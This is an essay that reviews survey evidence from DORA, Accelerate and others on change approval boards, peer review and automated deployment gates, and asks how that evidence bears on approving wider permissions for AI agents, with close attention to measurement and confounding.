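# Change approval boards and automated deployment gates: the evidence, and what it means for widening an AI agent's permissions

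## How software changes are approved, and how failure is counted

Organisations that run software for other people change it constantly. Developers add features and fix faults, and administrators adjust settings or grant access. A production change is any change to the software, configuration or access rights of a live system that real users depend on. Some of these changes break the service, so most IT organisations have a process for controlling them, according to DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a survey programme now at Google Cloud. The programme is unrelated to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has the same initials.

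The traditional control is external approval, in which a board or manager outside the team must approve a change before release. The board is usually called a change approval board or change advisory board (CAB), and DORA calls a formal process of this kind "heavyweight". In 2019 DORA reported that heavyweight approval slowed delivery, and that it had found no evidence that such approval came with a lower share of failed changes. If that is right, many organisations are delaying releases for a safeguard that does little.

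The other question is whether the answer carries over to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. For example, a shop's agent might read customers' complaints and draft refunds for a clerk to issue. If the shop then lets the agent issue refunds of up to £50 itself, it has made a permission grant, a decision that gives an agent standing access to more tools, data or actions than it had. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the card industry's security rulebook, separates access rights, which let a user reach some data, from privileges, which determine whether the user can only read that data or also change it. In those terms, the shop's agent could already reach the payment records and has now gained a privilege. Many companies would first want a sign-off, a named person's recorded approval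 without which the grant does not take effect. It is disputed whether a permission grant resembles a software change closely enough for evidence about one to inform the other.

### One change, three routes

Suppose a developer at an online shop writes a rule that holds any card payment above £500 for a fraud check if the delivery address is new. The developer has forgotten that the shop's database records amounts in pence, so the code compares each amount with 500 and the threshold is actually £5. There is also a problem outside the code. The rule is due to go live in the week the fraud team moves to new software, when nobody will be free to clear the held payments.

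To get a board's approval, a developer fills in a form and waits for a meeting. At WashU IT, the computing department of Washington University in St. Louis, the CAB meets every Wednesday at 10 a.m., and a change must come before it no later than the meeting in the week before release. A developer who finishes a change on a Wednesday afternoon must wait seven days to present it and can release it from the following Monday, twelve days after finishing. The form covers expected downtime, the departments and number of customers affected, the steps of the change, the test plan and the back-out plan (how to undo it). At Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah, the weekly board includes members from networking, security, data and operations, among others, and confirms that each change has plans for testing, rollback and verification. Notre Dame OIT's *Change Enablement* describes a similar weekly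 board of managers, whose chair makes the final decision.

Members of such a board review a plan. If the fraud team's manager has a seat, she will object to the date at once, and the board will have caught a real problem. The pence error will probably get past everyone, because the form describes the rule as the developer meant it. More generally, according to DORA's guidance, boards are good at spreading word of a change, but people that far from the work may not understand its implications.

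Peer review happens earlier. Another member of the team approves the change, usually by reading the altered lines before the developer merges them into the team's shared version. This can happen the same afternoon. The reviewer has a fair chance of spotting the missing conversion to pence if she has worked with the database, but almost none if she shares the developer's assumption. The amount of code she has to read also matters. In its guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council describes code review as tiring and most effective in small amounts, and suggests that organisations monitor reviewers' workload. She will know about the fraud team's move only if somebody has told her.

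An automated deployment gate is a check that software runs, and that lets a change proceed, stops it or reverses it without a person deciding each case. Gates usually come in a series, the deployment pipeline. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* (2022), guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends pipelines that test each change, look for anomalies, and either halt before production or roll the change back. For the payment rule this could go as follows:

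1. Within minutes of the merge, the pipeline runs the team's tests. If one of them places a £20 order to a new address and expects the payment to go through, it fails and the change stops there. If nobody wrote such a test, the change passes.
2. The pipeline releases the rule to a single machine or to 1% of customers. The trade calls these "one-box" and "canary" releases, and AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* lists both among the ways to limit how far a defect reaches.
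3. Monitors compare the share of held payments among those customers with the usual share. It has shot up, so the pipeline restores the old version.

The gate uses evidence that neither the board nor the reviewer had, namely the change's effect on real payments, but some real customers have to encounter the fault first. The gate also responds only to quantities that somebody chose to measure. If the fault had held payments from only one small country, the overall share might have moved too little to cross the threshold. The fraud team's absence would show up late, as a growing backlog of uncleared payments, quite possibly after the rule had reached everyone. Reversing the change restores the old code but doesn't bring back customers who have already given up and bought elsewhere.

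Organisations can combine these routes. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) recommends peer review together with automated limits, such as blocking any change, reviewed or not, that would push computing or storage costs above a set threshold.

### Why boards exist

Boards spread in large part through IT service management, the practice of running an organisation's computing as a set of services with defined procedures. Its best-known framework is ITIL. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide for its own staff, describes the three types of change in ITIL 4. A standard change is routine, low-risk, well documented and approved in advance. A normal change is assessed in proportion to its risk, and then a "change authority", a person or group chosen to suit the type of change, authorises it. An emergency change, such as an urgent security patch, gets a quicker decision,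 with the full review afterwards. At the online shop, renewing a security certificate by the usual procedure would be a standard change, and adding the new payment rule would be a normal one. Switching the rule off once it had begun to hold every payment would be an emergency change.

This scheme does not send every change to a board. According to Metro State's guide, the Change Advisory Board gives expert advice on high-impact changes, and ITIL 4 encourages organisations to authorise other changes through peer review or automated tests. Karu (2023), who worked on that year's revision of the ITIL practices, complains that organisations "sadly and wrongly" turned it into a Change Approval Board. He also says that a team can skip, lighten or fully automate many formal steps when a change has little effect on other teams. The more recent *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, from ITSM.tools, reports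 that Version 5 at first left the ITIL 4 practice guides unchanged, with updates planned for the second half of 2026. Organisations are often stricter than the framework, as at Notre Dame, where every major change needs the board's approval.

Coordination is one good reason to have a board, as the fraud team's move shows. Another is auditing, because compliance and security managers have to show that somebody with authority approved each change, and the minutes of a weekly meeting are convenient evidence.

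Segregation of duties is the rule that nobody may be the sole approver of their own change. It guards against fraud as well as error. A developer who can release code without review could send a fraction of each payment to a private account, but under this rule they would need an accomplice. DORA's 2019 report names the card industry's standard (PCI DSS) and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as examples of rules that often require segregation of duties.

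A colleague on the same team can be the second person this requirement calls for, so the requirement does not settle the case for a board. DORA's report argues that peer review meets the purpose of the rule, provided a change management system records who wrote each change and logs an authenticated approval. Stanford UIT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy* takes this approach for card payments, with someone other than the author reviewing each code change.

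Under PCI DSS, an organisation that reviews code by hand needs a knowledgeable reviewer other than the author, as well as management approval before release. The standard defines management loosely enough that one person with formal responsibility for releases qualifies, provided they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. Three people (the author, reviewer and approver) can therefore meet these requirements without holding a meeting. The standard also accepts automated code review, though any change to the production environment still needs documented approval by authorised parties.

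NIST comes closer to asking for a board. Its catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls*, covers separation of duties and change approval in separate controls, and only the control on change approval mentions boards. Under that control, the organisation decides which types of change need formal control, reviews and approves or rejects those changes, and oversees the process through a body that meets on a schedule or when conditions chosen by the organisation arise. NIST's commentary gives Change Advisory Boards as an example. An organisation that follows this control needs a body to oversee its changes, but this does not mean the body must vote on every payment rule. For selected components, NIST has a separate option called dual authorisation, which requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement a change.

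### What counts as a failure

Comparing these routes requires a measure of how changes turn out. DORA's surveys made four measures standard in the industry. The table gives invented figures for two teams that each make 100 changes, one at a time, over 50 working days.

| Measure | What it counts | Team with 2 failures | Team with 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases to production | 2 a day | 2 a day |
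| Lead time | Time from committing code (saving it to the shared record) to running it in production | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Change failure rate | Share of production changes that degrade service and need a fix or reversal | 2% | 10% |
| Restore time | Time to repair service after a failure | 3 hours | 6 minutes |

On change failure rate the team with 2 failures looks five times better. Now add a fact that none of the four measures includes. Each of its failures stopped payments for all customers, while the team with 10 failures released to 1% of customers first and caught every fault there. If customers attempt 10,000 payments an hour, the damage is the number of failures, times the hours each lasted, times the payments hit per hour:

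- Team with 2 failures: 2 × 3 × 10,000 = 60,000 failed payments.
- Team with 10 failures: 10 × 0.1 × 100 = 100 failed payments.

The team with the lower failure rate did 600 times as much harm. Restore time accounts for a factor of 30, but the table omits the number of customers each failure reached, which accounts for a factor of 100. Restore time also misses some kinds of harm, such as when a change exposes card numbers for only six minutes.

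The failure rate also depends on what an organisation counts as one change. DORA's 2019 questionnaire asked what percentage of changes degraded service and needed repair. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, gives the current definition as a share of deployments. If the team with 2 failures had bundled its 100 changes into ten weekly releases, its batch size (how much change it releases at once) would have been ten changes, and two bad releases would have meant a failure rate of 2% when counted by changes and 20% when counted by deployments. Smaller changes are also easier to recover from, according to Harvey.

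*A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) describes how DORA has revised its measures. Restore time used to cover any incident that affected users, including a power cut at a data centre. Since 2023 it has covered only failures caused by a change, under the name "failed deployment recovery time". In 2024 DORA added a fifth measure, the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs. In the first study, in 2014, change failure rate did not correlate significantly with the other three measures, and DORA left it out of that year's definition of IT performance.

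A board might prevent few failures but still prevent the worst ones. If the team with 10 small failures also had a three-hour outage, it would have 11 failures in 100 changes and 30,100 failed payments. A board that prevented only that outage would lower the failure rate from 11% to 10%, a difference that a survey could easily miss, but it would prevent 30,000 failed payments.

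## The DORA surveys and Accelerate on external approval

The finding that external approval slows delivery without making changes safer rests mainly on three publications with overlapping authors. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim all worked on Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, an early survey of DevOps, the practice of having the people who write software share responsibility for running it. Their book *Accelerate*, published in March 2018, pooled that survey with those of the next three years. DORA returned to the subject in 2019 with new questions. The table shows what each publication reported about teams that needed external approval.

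| Publication | Responses | Speed | Restore time | Change failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet Labs, 2014 | Over 9,200 | Much lower | No effect | "Only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes" |
| Forsgren and colleagues, 2018 | Over 23,000 in the whole project | Lower | Longer | No correlation |
| DORA, 2019 | Almost 1,000 | Lower delivery performance overall | No separate figure | No evidence of a reduction |

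The book's data include the 2014 responses, so its result is not an independent confirmation of the earlier one.

### The 2014 report

Respondents from 110 countries answered the survey in December 2013. Puppet Labs listed peer-reviewed change approval first among its top five predictors of IT performance, which it scored from deployment frequency, lead time and restore time. Teams scored lower if they needed external approval to deploy and higher if they relied on peer review. External approval made no difference to restore times, so the lower score must have come from deployment frequency, lead time or both.

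The report is less dismissive than the later publications about the effect on failures, because it still describes a reduction, though a negligible one. Humble similarly wrote that boards did "almost nothing to improve stability" in *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014), a post on his website Continuous Delivery. Neither text gives a number for the effect.

There is also reason not to read much into the weak result, since change failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice in this survey. Automated testing correlated with shorter lead times, and monitoring with faster repair, but neither correlated with fewer failed changes. Most engineers would still say that tests catch faults, so it seems likelier that the measure was too crude to detect the benefit. If so, it could also have missed the benefit of a competent board. The measure wasn't pure noise, though, since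 high-performing organisations reported half the failure rate of the others.

### Four arrangements compared

Chapter 7 of *Accelerate* compares four ways of approving changes. *Management Practices for Software*, a reader's notes on the chapter, gives the results:

- Where an external body approved every production change, delivery performance was lower.
- Where only high-risk changes needed approval, there was no significant correlation with performance.
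- Where teams used peer review, performance was higher.
- Where there was no approval process, performance was also higher.

A table near the end of the book by Forsgren and colleagues repeats the results for peer review and for no approval process.

The result for high-risk changes is important for organisations that follow ITIL 4's advice and keep the board for high-impact changes. Forsgren and colleagues found neither a penalty nor a benefit in delivery performance from this arrangement. But delivery performance mostly measures speed and repair time, so the result is little evidence of whether the extra approval prevented failures.

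*Accelerate* also looks at external approval against each measure separately, in a passage that the consultant Alex Yates quotes in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. External approval was "negatively correlated" with deployment frequency, restore time and lead time, and had no correlation with change failure rate. Taken literally, a negative correlation with lead time would mean that approval made lead time shorter. The authors clearly mean that teams did worse on the measure, because they add that approval slows things down. They conclude that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

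If failures are equally common with or without a board, and changes and repairs take longer with one, then the board slows work with no visible benefit. It doesn't follow that boards cause failures. *Accelerate* still recommends approval, through peer review combined with a deployment pipeline that detects and rejects bad changes.

*Accelerate* argues that boards catch so little because of the scale of the changes. Hundreds of engineers may have written tens of thousands of lines, and people who don't know the inside of the system have little chance of predicting what that code will do in production. The book calls this "risk management theater", a process that mostly allows people to say afterwards that they followed it. This is a good reason not to expect a board to notice a detail in the code, such as a payment threshold being in pence, but it doesn't apply to problems outside the code,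 such as the fraud team being away that week.

### Heavyweight approval and a clear process

For its 2019 report, DORA created two constructs. A construct is something researchers cannot observe directly, such as job satisfaction, so they infer it from answers to several related questions. The "heavyweight" construct measured how far significant changes needed external approval. The "clear process" construct measured whether people knew the steps from "submitted" to "accepted" for every type of change they usually made, and whether they were confident of getting changes approved in good time.

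An approval process can be both clear and heavyweight. DORA introduced the clear process as a "lightweight" one but didn't specify who approves changes in its description. A board that publishes its rules and deadlines, as WashU IT's does, might score well for clarity and still count as heavyweight. DORA also reported that just explaining the existing process better improves performance.

Respondents with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA sorted teams into four groups by their answers on the four delivery measures. Low performers made up 12% of teams and elite performers 20%. The typical low performer released between once a month and once every six months and reported that 46–60% of its changes failed. The typical elite performer released several times a day and reported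 a failure rate of 15% or less.

A ratio of 2.6 can sound like a bigger difference than it is. Low performers made up 12% of the whole sample. If half of all respondents had heavyweight approval, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with about 7% of the other half. Most teams with heavyweight approval would still have been in one of the three better groups.

DORA then tested the main argument for boards, that formal approval is associated with a lower change failure rate, and found no evidence for it, though this doesn't establish that the rates were equal. Teams with heavyweight approval were more likely to be low performers, and low performers had by far the highest failure rates, so heavyweight approval may be associated with more failures. In its summary of key findings, DORA went further and wrote that such approval harms both speed and stability.

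### Where the accounts conflict

The 2014 report found no effect of external approval on restore time, but *Accelerate* found that external approval was correlated with slower repair. The book had three more years of data, so a modest effect may have become visible, or the later respondents may have been different. External approval could slow repair because a repair is usually a production change, and if it has to wait for approval, the outage lasts longer. An organisation with a fast route for emergency changes would avoid most of that delay.

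DORA's 2019 report says its previous research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which can be read in two ways. In normal statistical usage, it means that more approval went with fewer failures, which would be evidence in favour of boards. DORA may instead have meant that approval was bad for the failure rate, using the phrase as loosely as *Accelerate* does in "negatively correlated with lead time". LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, reads it the second way and says heavy change management "actually increased risk".

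Neither reading fits the source. DORA's footnote cites the 2014 report, which found only a negligible effect. In the next paragraph, DORA reports finding no evidence of lower failure rates and cites the same report as consistent with that. The sentence is probably a slip, and I would not treat it as evidence in either direction.

### From more approvals to more failures

DORA also tested an explanation of how approval could make releases riskier, and reported that its data supported it. The explanation runs as follows:

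1. Each extra approval makes a finished change wait longer.
2. While it waits, the team finishes others. It releases them all together, so releases become larger and rarer.
3. A larger release alters more of the live system at once. If the service breaks, any of the changes could be responsible, or some combination of them.
4. More releases fail. Managers respond by adding another approval, and the delay grows again.

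In its current guidance, DORA calls this a vicious cycle and advises organisations to respond to failures by making changes quicker and safer to release.

Some of the increase at the fourth step may come from counting failures per release instead of per change. If a team bundles ten changes into each weekly release, two bad changes in a hundred can become two failed releases in ten. Batching also does real harm, because the team has to find the bad change among ten and may have to withdraw the nine good ones with it.

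The explanation is also hard to reconcile with *Accelerate*. If approvals lead to larger batches, and larger batches lead to more failures, then teams with external approval should have higher failure rates, but *Accelerate* found no correlation. Boards may prevent some failures while the delay they impose causes about as many, in which case an organisation would do best to keep the review and remove the delay. Or the batch effect may be real but too weak to affect the overall rate. The surveys can't show which explanation is right because their results come from different samples and different questions.

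### Other surveys

Martin Fowler, a software developer who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate*, said he would trust its results more once other teams had confirmed them using different approaches. Other teams have since studied approval boards, but mostly with surveys as well.

*The New Change Management*, by the research firm Forrester, has the closest matching result on failures. It found that sending every change to a CAB was not correlated with better availability, business results or change failure rate. Availability is useful here because it reflects how long outages last, which the failure rate does not. Redgate, a vendor of database tools, found that 38% of its respondents needed a CAB's approval for database deployments, rising to 46% in financial services. It found evidence that the boards lengthened lead times, but none that they lowered defect rates.

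Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* surveyed over 2,400 people and measured what it called "orthodox" approval: a committee approves changes, several levels of management must agree, changes happen only in set windows, and whoever requests a change cannot carry it out. Firms with a lot of orthodox approval were about nine times as likely to be highly inefficient as firms with little of it (83% against 9%).

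The nine-times figure measures inefficiency, not failure. Puppet and CircleCI counted a process as efficient if it needed only one approval, imposed a wait of less than two weeks, required little documentation, used a qualified approver and produced changes that nobody had to back out. Only the last criterion relates to failure. A firm that requires several managers to approve each change is inefficient partly by definition.

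Puppet and CircleCI's measure of "implementation success" is more relevant, though it combines change failure rate with deployment frequency, so a firm can score badly just by releasing rarely. Both groups of firms with heavy orthodox approval scored low on it. One of these groups, mostly mid-sized companies, also had the most automation of any group in the survey. Puppet and CircleCI report that this group shipped changes less often and that its changes succeeded less often.

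People in those same companies said that colleagues commonly rubber-stamped changes or bypassed the process without consequences, yet they thought more highly of their process than any other group did. Firms that relied on automation and let teams approve their own changes had the best implementation success but thought less of their process. Puppet and CircleCI suggest that their opinion is lower because frequent releases produce frequent incidents. At 500 changes a week, a 1% failure rate means one incident every working day. Rubber-stamping is a problem for all of these surveys, because a respondent can truthfully say that a board approves every change even if nobody on the board reads them.

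A smaller survey helps to separate the effect of an outside approver from the effect of a meeting. *Compliance through Continuous Delivery* (Fenton, 2025) reports on 50 respondents from financial firms, surveyed by Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software. Each firm's delivery score, out of 100, is based only on deployment frequency and lead time, so the survey can't show whether approval prevented failures.

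Firms that used a cross-department committee scored badly whatever else was in their approval chain. In *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals*, Octopus's summary of the survey, Fleming puts their scores about 40–60% below those of firms with complicated chains but no committee. Firms could still deliver quickly with outside approval if they had no committee. Where the team, then its manager, then other departments approved a change, the median score was 68.8, compared with 56.2 where only the team and its manager did. Fenton had expected the shorter chain to do best, and across the whole survey more approvals did mean slower delivery, and the median score with one approval was three times that with six. The answers came from 50 firms and were spread over many arrangements, so some of these medians probably rest on a handful of respondents. Still, the pattern suggests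 much of the delay comes from waiting for a committee to meet.

Kim's earlier studies of high-performing IT organisations, done with the IT Process Institute in the 2000s, linked strong change controls with good performance, but strong controls don't have to include a board. A team can instead make the only way into production a pipeline that logs and tests every change and requires a colleague's approval. *Accelerate*, which Kim co-wrote, later recommended something close to this. *The Visible Ops Handbook*, which grew out of the earlier studies, is among the sources Yates cites for an estimate that changes cause around 80% of outages. That would explain why organisations want to control changes, but it doesn't show that a board is a good way to do it.

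### What DORA recommends, and what it leaves to the board

DORA prefers peer review of every change, backed by automated tests and monitoring. It also advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny, and it lists treating all changes alike as a common mistake. This advice is sensible but has little basis in the surveys. The closest arrangement they covered was external approval of high-risk changes only, which was not associated with better or worse performance.

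DORA recommends making the normal change process fast enough for emergencies too. Fenton explains that when the normal process is slow, organisations create an urgent one that skips the usual checks, and the changes that go through it are the most likely to cause trouble.

For organisations that already have a board, Yates suggests letting changes bypass it under four conditions. The team must have stayed within its error budget (the amount of unreliability it allows its service) for the past 30 days. The change must go through an automated pipeline, be reviewed by a colleague, and pass tests that cover an agreed share of the code. Because the exemption depends partly on the team's recent record, a team whose service becomes too unreliable has to go back to the board.

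DORA argued in 2019 that nobody can approve each change individually when teams release continuously, and that a board should instead coordinate teams and keep them informed about one another's changes. At the online shop, the developer would learn about the fraud team's move from the board. DORA also wants boards to give teams guidance and resources to improve how they release software.

DORA accepts that boards can have a say in business decisions that need higher-level sign-off, such as whether to launch sooner and accept more risk, so its case against external approval is mainly about detailed review of individual changes by people far from the work. Letting an agent issue refunds of up to £50 involves code, but it is also a decision about how much money the shop is willing to risk, and DORA's objection to boards applies much less clearly to that decision.

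## What the survey method can and cannot show

The DORA surveys are much better evidence that external approval slows delivery than that it doesn't prevent failures. This is mainly because of how the surveys measured failure, and because surveying people only once can reveal little about causes.

### How answers become findings

Nobody has a list of everyone who works on software, so DORA cannot draw names at random. For its 2019 survey, DORA wrote to its own and its sponsors' contacts, advertised on email lists and social media, and asked people to pass the survey on (snowball sampling). Each respondent answered once and described delivery for the main application or service they worked on.

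DORA asked respondents for facts about delivery, such as which of six bands matched how often they deployed. For most practices, it instead asked how strongly they agreed with each of several statements, then combined the answers into one score for a construct such as heavyweight approval. In *What We Learned from Four Years of Sciencing*, a talk from her time as DORA's chief executive, Nicole Forsgren lists the statements behind a measure of team culture, including "On my team, new ideas are welcomed."

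Before combining answers, the researchers use factor analysis to check that the statements belong together. It finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. For the 2014 survey they wrote five statements about how an organisation learns of failures, and the answers fell into two groups, which meant the statements measured two constructs rather than one. The first group covered hearing from customers and from the network operations centre, and the second covered alerts from monitoring systems and warnings about overloaded machines.

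This check catches badly matched questions, but it can't show that the answers are true. An engineer who wrongly believes that her board never stops anything will give consistent but false answers to every question that touches on this.

DORA sorts respondents into performance groups using cluster analysis. Its version starts with each respondent as a separate group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The researchers use statistical criteria to help choose how many groups to keep. The labels, from low to elite, describe a position within one year's sample. The elite share rose from 7% in 2018 to 20% in 2019, which DORA took as a sign that excellence was spreading. That may be right, but the rise could also reflect a different mix of respondents, because DORA did not follow the same people from year to year and the share from Asia had halved.

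DORA fits a statistical model that estimates how strongly each practice is associated with each outcome when several practices are considered together. For most links in the 2019 model, it reported p < 0.001, meaning that if no link existed, chance would produce one at least that strong in fewer than one sample in a thousand. The link between change approvals and delivery performance was one of seven that met only the weaker threshold of p < 0.05, or fewer than one sample in twenty.

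### Who answers

In 2019 DORA wrote that its sample was "likely limited to organizations and teams that are familiar with DevOps". The 2014 sample also leaned toward such teams. Puppet Labs reported that 57% of respondents were adopting DevOps practices or already had. In his foreword to the book by Forsgren and colleagues, Martin Fowler wondered how well the people surveyed reflected IT in general. He also worried about confirmation bias, because the conclusions matched much of what he had been advocating.

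A skewed sample can still give a fair comparison. If boards are useless everywhere, they will look useless among DevOps enthusiasts too. But the comparison will mislead if the boards these respondents deal with are unusual. An insurer with a competent board and no staff who follow DevOps mailing lists would probably never enter the sample. An engineer who has read for years that boards are just for show, and who has to present to one every week, is much more likely to see the survey and fill it in.

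Puppet Labs conceded that its sampling wasn't truly random but argued that the sample was large and diverse enough to represent the profession. Diversity does help, but making the sample larger doesn't, because ten times as many invitations through the same channels mostly bring in more of the same kind of people. DORA's claim of a 3% margin of error in 2019 has the same weakness, since the usual formula for a margin of error assumes a random sample.

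For its *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023*, DORA recruited some respondents through a panel, which gave it some control over who took part. It also compared its sample with a survey of over 70,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. DORA's respondents included more women, more disabled people and more employees of large organisations. The comparison is a useful check on demographics, but it can't show whether people who dislike approval boards are more likely to respond.

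### A weak measure of failure

Puppet Labs left change failure rate out of its 2014 performance score because the measures in such a score have to correlate, otherwise adding them up makes little sense. Its finding that IT performance fell with external approval therefore doesn't account for how often changes failed.

The failure rate showed no link with any specific practice that year, even automated testing, so its lack of a link with boards is weak evidence about boards in particular. Random errors in the answers probably don't explain the pattern. With 9,200 responses, even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, so the errors would have had to hide almost all of any real link. A systematic error seems more likely. Respondents may have counted different things as a change or a failure. Teams with careful monitoring may also notice small failures that careless teams miss,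 so good practice could lower the true failure rate while raising the reported one.

The 2014 results also seem inconsistent. Puppet Labs reported that high performers had half the failure rate of everyone else, even though it defined performance by the three measures that did not correlate with failure rate. Both statements could be true if only the best teams differed from the rest, but Puppet Labs doesn't explain the discrepancy.

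*A Taxonomy of Software Delivery Performance Profiles* (Forsgren, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020), an academic version of the research, also leaves out the failure rate. It sorts 7,522 technical professionals into three groups by release frequency, lead time and restore time. The paper draws on 9,292 completed questionnaires, with a mix of industries very close to that of the 2014 survey, so the data are likely the same and the omission is probably not a second, independent reason to distrust the measure. Some of the reporting is also careless. The paper counts respondents from 261 countries, which is more than exist, and its largest group is labeled low performers in the text but medium performers in a table.

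By 2019 DORA was again using the failure rate as one of the four measures that defined its groups. Respondents chose from six bands, the lowest being 0–15%. The typical elite, high and medium performer all chose that band, and these three groups made up almost nine-tenths of the sample. A team that cut its failure rate from 14% to 2% would have given the same answer before and after. The averages still differed significantly between elite performers and the other two groups, but not between high and medium performers.

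A board could therefore prevent most of a typical team's failures without changing that team's answer. DORA's finding of "no evidence" that heavyweight approval reduced failures came from this question. The finding describes the result accurately, but the question was unlikely to detect a benefit from boards even if there was one.

DORA's usual reply to doubts about self-reported answers is that the alternative is also unreliable. In her talk, Forsgren asked the audience who loved the data from their log files. An article for TechBeacon by researchers on the State of DevOps surveys makes the same point. DX's *Measuring via Surveys Versus Systems* summarises a paper by Forsgren and Mik Kersten on what surveys can add to system data. (DX, which studies developer productivity, had just announced that Forsgren was joining it.)

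A log may record when a release happened, but somebody still has to decide whether it failed. A survey can also cover thousands of organisations, while most companies keep their logs private. But employees may still misremember last year's failure rate. The best check on their answers would be a large set of change records from many firms, such as the one a UK regulator later collected.

### Delay on both sides of the comparison

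DORA's best-known figure on approval is that respondents with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Lead time is one of the four measures that define a low performer, and waiting for a board lengthens lead time, so the figure partly reflects the wait itself.

At Washington University, a finished change can wait twelve days for release. A team there that sent every change through the board could hardly join the elite group, whose typical lead time was under a day, even if none of its changes failed. Twelve days is in the band typical of medium performers, and a second committee or a missed meeting could easily push a team into the band of one to six months typical of low performers.

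The figure is still useful for judging how much delay approval causes, but it is weak evidence about safety. It also rests on few people, since only about 120 respondents were low performers. If half the sample had heavyweight approval, about 87 of those low performers would have had it and about 33 would not. Even if the sample were random, with numbers that small the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.8.

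DORA avoided the circularity by also testing approval against the failure rate alone. This is the right comparison, but it depends entirely on the survey question with the 0–15% band.

Junade Ali, who runs his own surveys of software engineers, goes further, arguing in an article on the technology publishing site HackerNoon that DORA's outcome measures are "entirely based on speed". That is true of the performance scores from 2014 and the 2020 paper, but not of the four measures, which include a failure rate. His own polling found that the public cares most about data security, accurate data and preventing serious bugs, and least about speed. If a board existed to prevent rare, severe failures, none of DORA's measures would show much of its benefit.

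DORA answers this kind of criticism by saying that speed and stability go together. It reported in 2019 that the fastest teams had also been the most stable for six years in a row. Part of this result is automatic, because groups sorted by their answers to certain questions will differ significantly on those questions. But the sorting doesn't require the same group to do best every time. If speed normally reduced stability, one would expect a group of fast teams with many failures, and DORA did not find one in 2019.

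Another explanation for this pattern, according to Ali, is that people who feel good about their workplace may give favourable answers to everything. If you asked people whether their colleagues eat their greens and whether they exercise, he suggests, the happier ones would say yes to both. Survey researchers call this common method bias, and DORA's researchers tested for it. If one general attitude lay behind all the answers, factor analysis should have found one dominant factor. In the data for the 2020 paper, Forsgren and colleagues found five factors, and none accounted for all the questions. They then adjusted every correlation for the amount a shared answering style might contribute, and all the significant correlations stayed significant.

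These tests make it unlikely that mood explains everything. The second is less demanding than it sounds, because with thousands of respondents even a small correlation remains significant after adjustment. Both tests check for bias in how people answer, so they would not detect a real difference between services with boards and those without.

### Prediction and cause

Suppose a company runs 100 risky services, such as payments, and 100 simple ones, such as a page of office events. Each service has the same number of changes. Without a board, 10% of changes to risky services and 4% of changes to simple ones fail. The company sensibly assigns boards to 80 of the risky services and only 20 of the simple ones.

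- The services without a board are 20 risky and 80 simple ones. Their failure rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%.
- The services with a board are 80 risky and 20 simple ones. If the board does nothing, their failure rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 4% = 8.8%.
- If the board prevents 41% of failures, the rate with a board falls to 8.8% × 0.59 = 5.2%.

A researcher who surveyed this company would find a failure rate of 5.2% both with and without a board, and would report no correlation, even though the board prevents 40% of failures. If the board prevented only 20%, it would look harmful, because the services it covered would have a failure rate of 7.0%, compared with 5.2% for those without a board.

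The riskiness of the service is a confounder because it affects both whether a team has a board and how often its changes fail. A researcher who knew which services were risky could compare teams whose services carry similar risk. Among risky services, the failure rate would be 5.9% with an effective board and 10% without one. Among simple services, it would be 2.4% and 4%.

In 2019 DORA controlled for industry, company size and respondents' years of experience. None of these measures how risky a service is, since one bank may run both a payment system and a page listing office events. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and suggested that heavyweight processes and tightly coupled systems were the main reasons. Tight coupling could be a confounder, because when altering one part of a system can break another, changes are slower and more likely to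 fail, and managers have more reason to want a board.

The bias can also hide harm caused by a board. Suppose all services are equally risky and 6% of changes fail at an ordinary company. Boards are most common at wealthy, cautious companies that also pay for thorough testing, which on its own would lower the rate to 4%. The board then delays changes until they pile up into large releases, which raises failures by half, back to 6%. The researcher again finds no correlation.

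A correlation of zero is therefore possible whether a board prevents 41% of failures or increases them by 50%. The first bias is probably common, because companies tend to put boards where failure would be expensive, and ITIL 4 recommends them for high-impact changes. Nobody can tell from the surveys how large that bias is or whether opposite biases cancel it.

The favourable results for peer review have the same problem, because teams that approve their own changes this way may have simpler services or more skilled staff to begin with. An anonymous reviewer of *Accelerate* gives an analogy in a public reading log: patients whose doctors give them lollipops have excellent survival rates, because the lollipops go to children who have come for a check-up.

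The researchers are aware of the difference between correlation and cause. In *The Stats*, an appendix to *Accelerate*, they warn that a third variable can always explain why two others move together. But they put some of their findings in a separate category, "inferential prediction", which they describe as concerning the impact of one construct on another. In her talk, Forsgren gave three conditions under which the team would go beyond correlation:

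1. The study follows the same subjects over time.
2. The study is a randomised experiment.
3. The researchers start from a theory that says what the data should look like.

She said the DORA surveys did not meet the first two conditions, so the predictive claims depend on theory. For approval, the theory might be that each extra handover adds waiting time, so teams with boards should be slower. If the data fit this theory, the researchers say external approval predicts lower performance.

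Having a theory in advance protects against mistaking chance correlations for real ones, which is easy to do when searching through hundreds of survey questions. But a theory helps to establish a cause only if rival explanations predict different results. If risky services are slow to change and also tend to have approval boards, then teams with boards will be slower even if the boards add no delay. The survey would show the same correlation if the boards did cause the delay.

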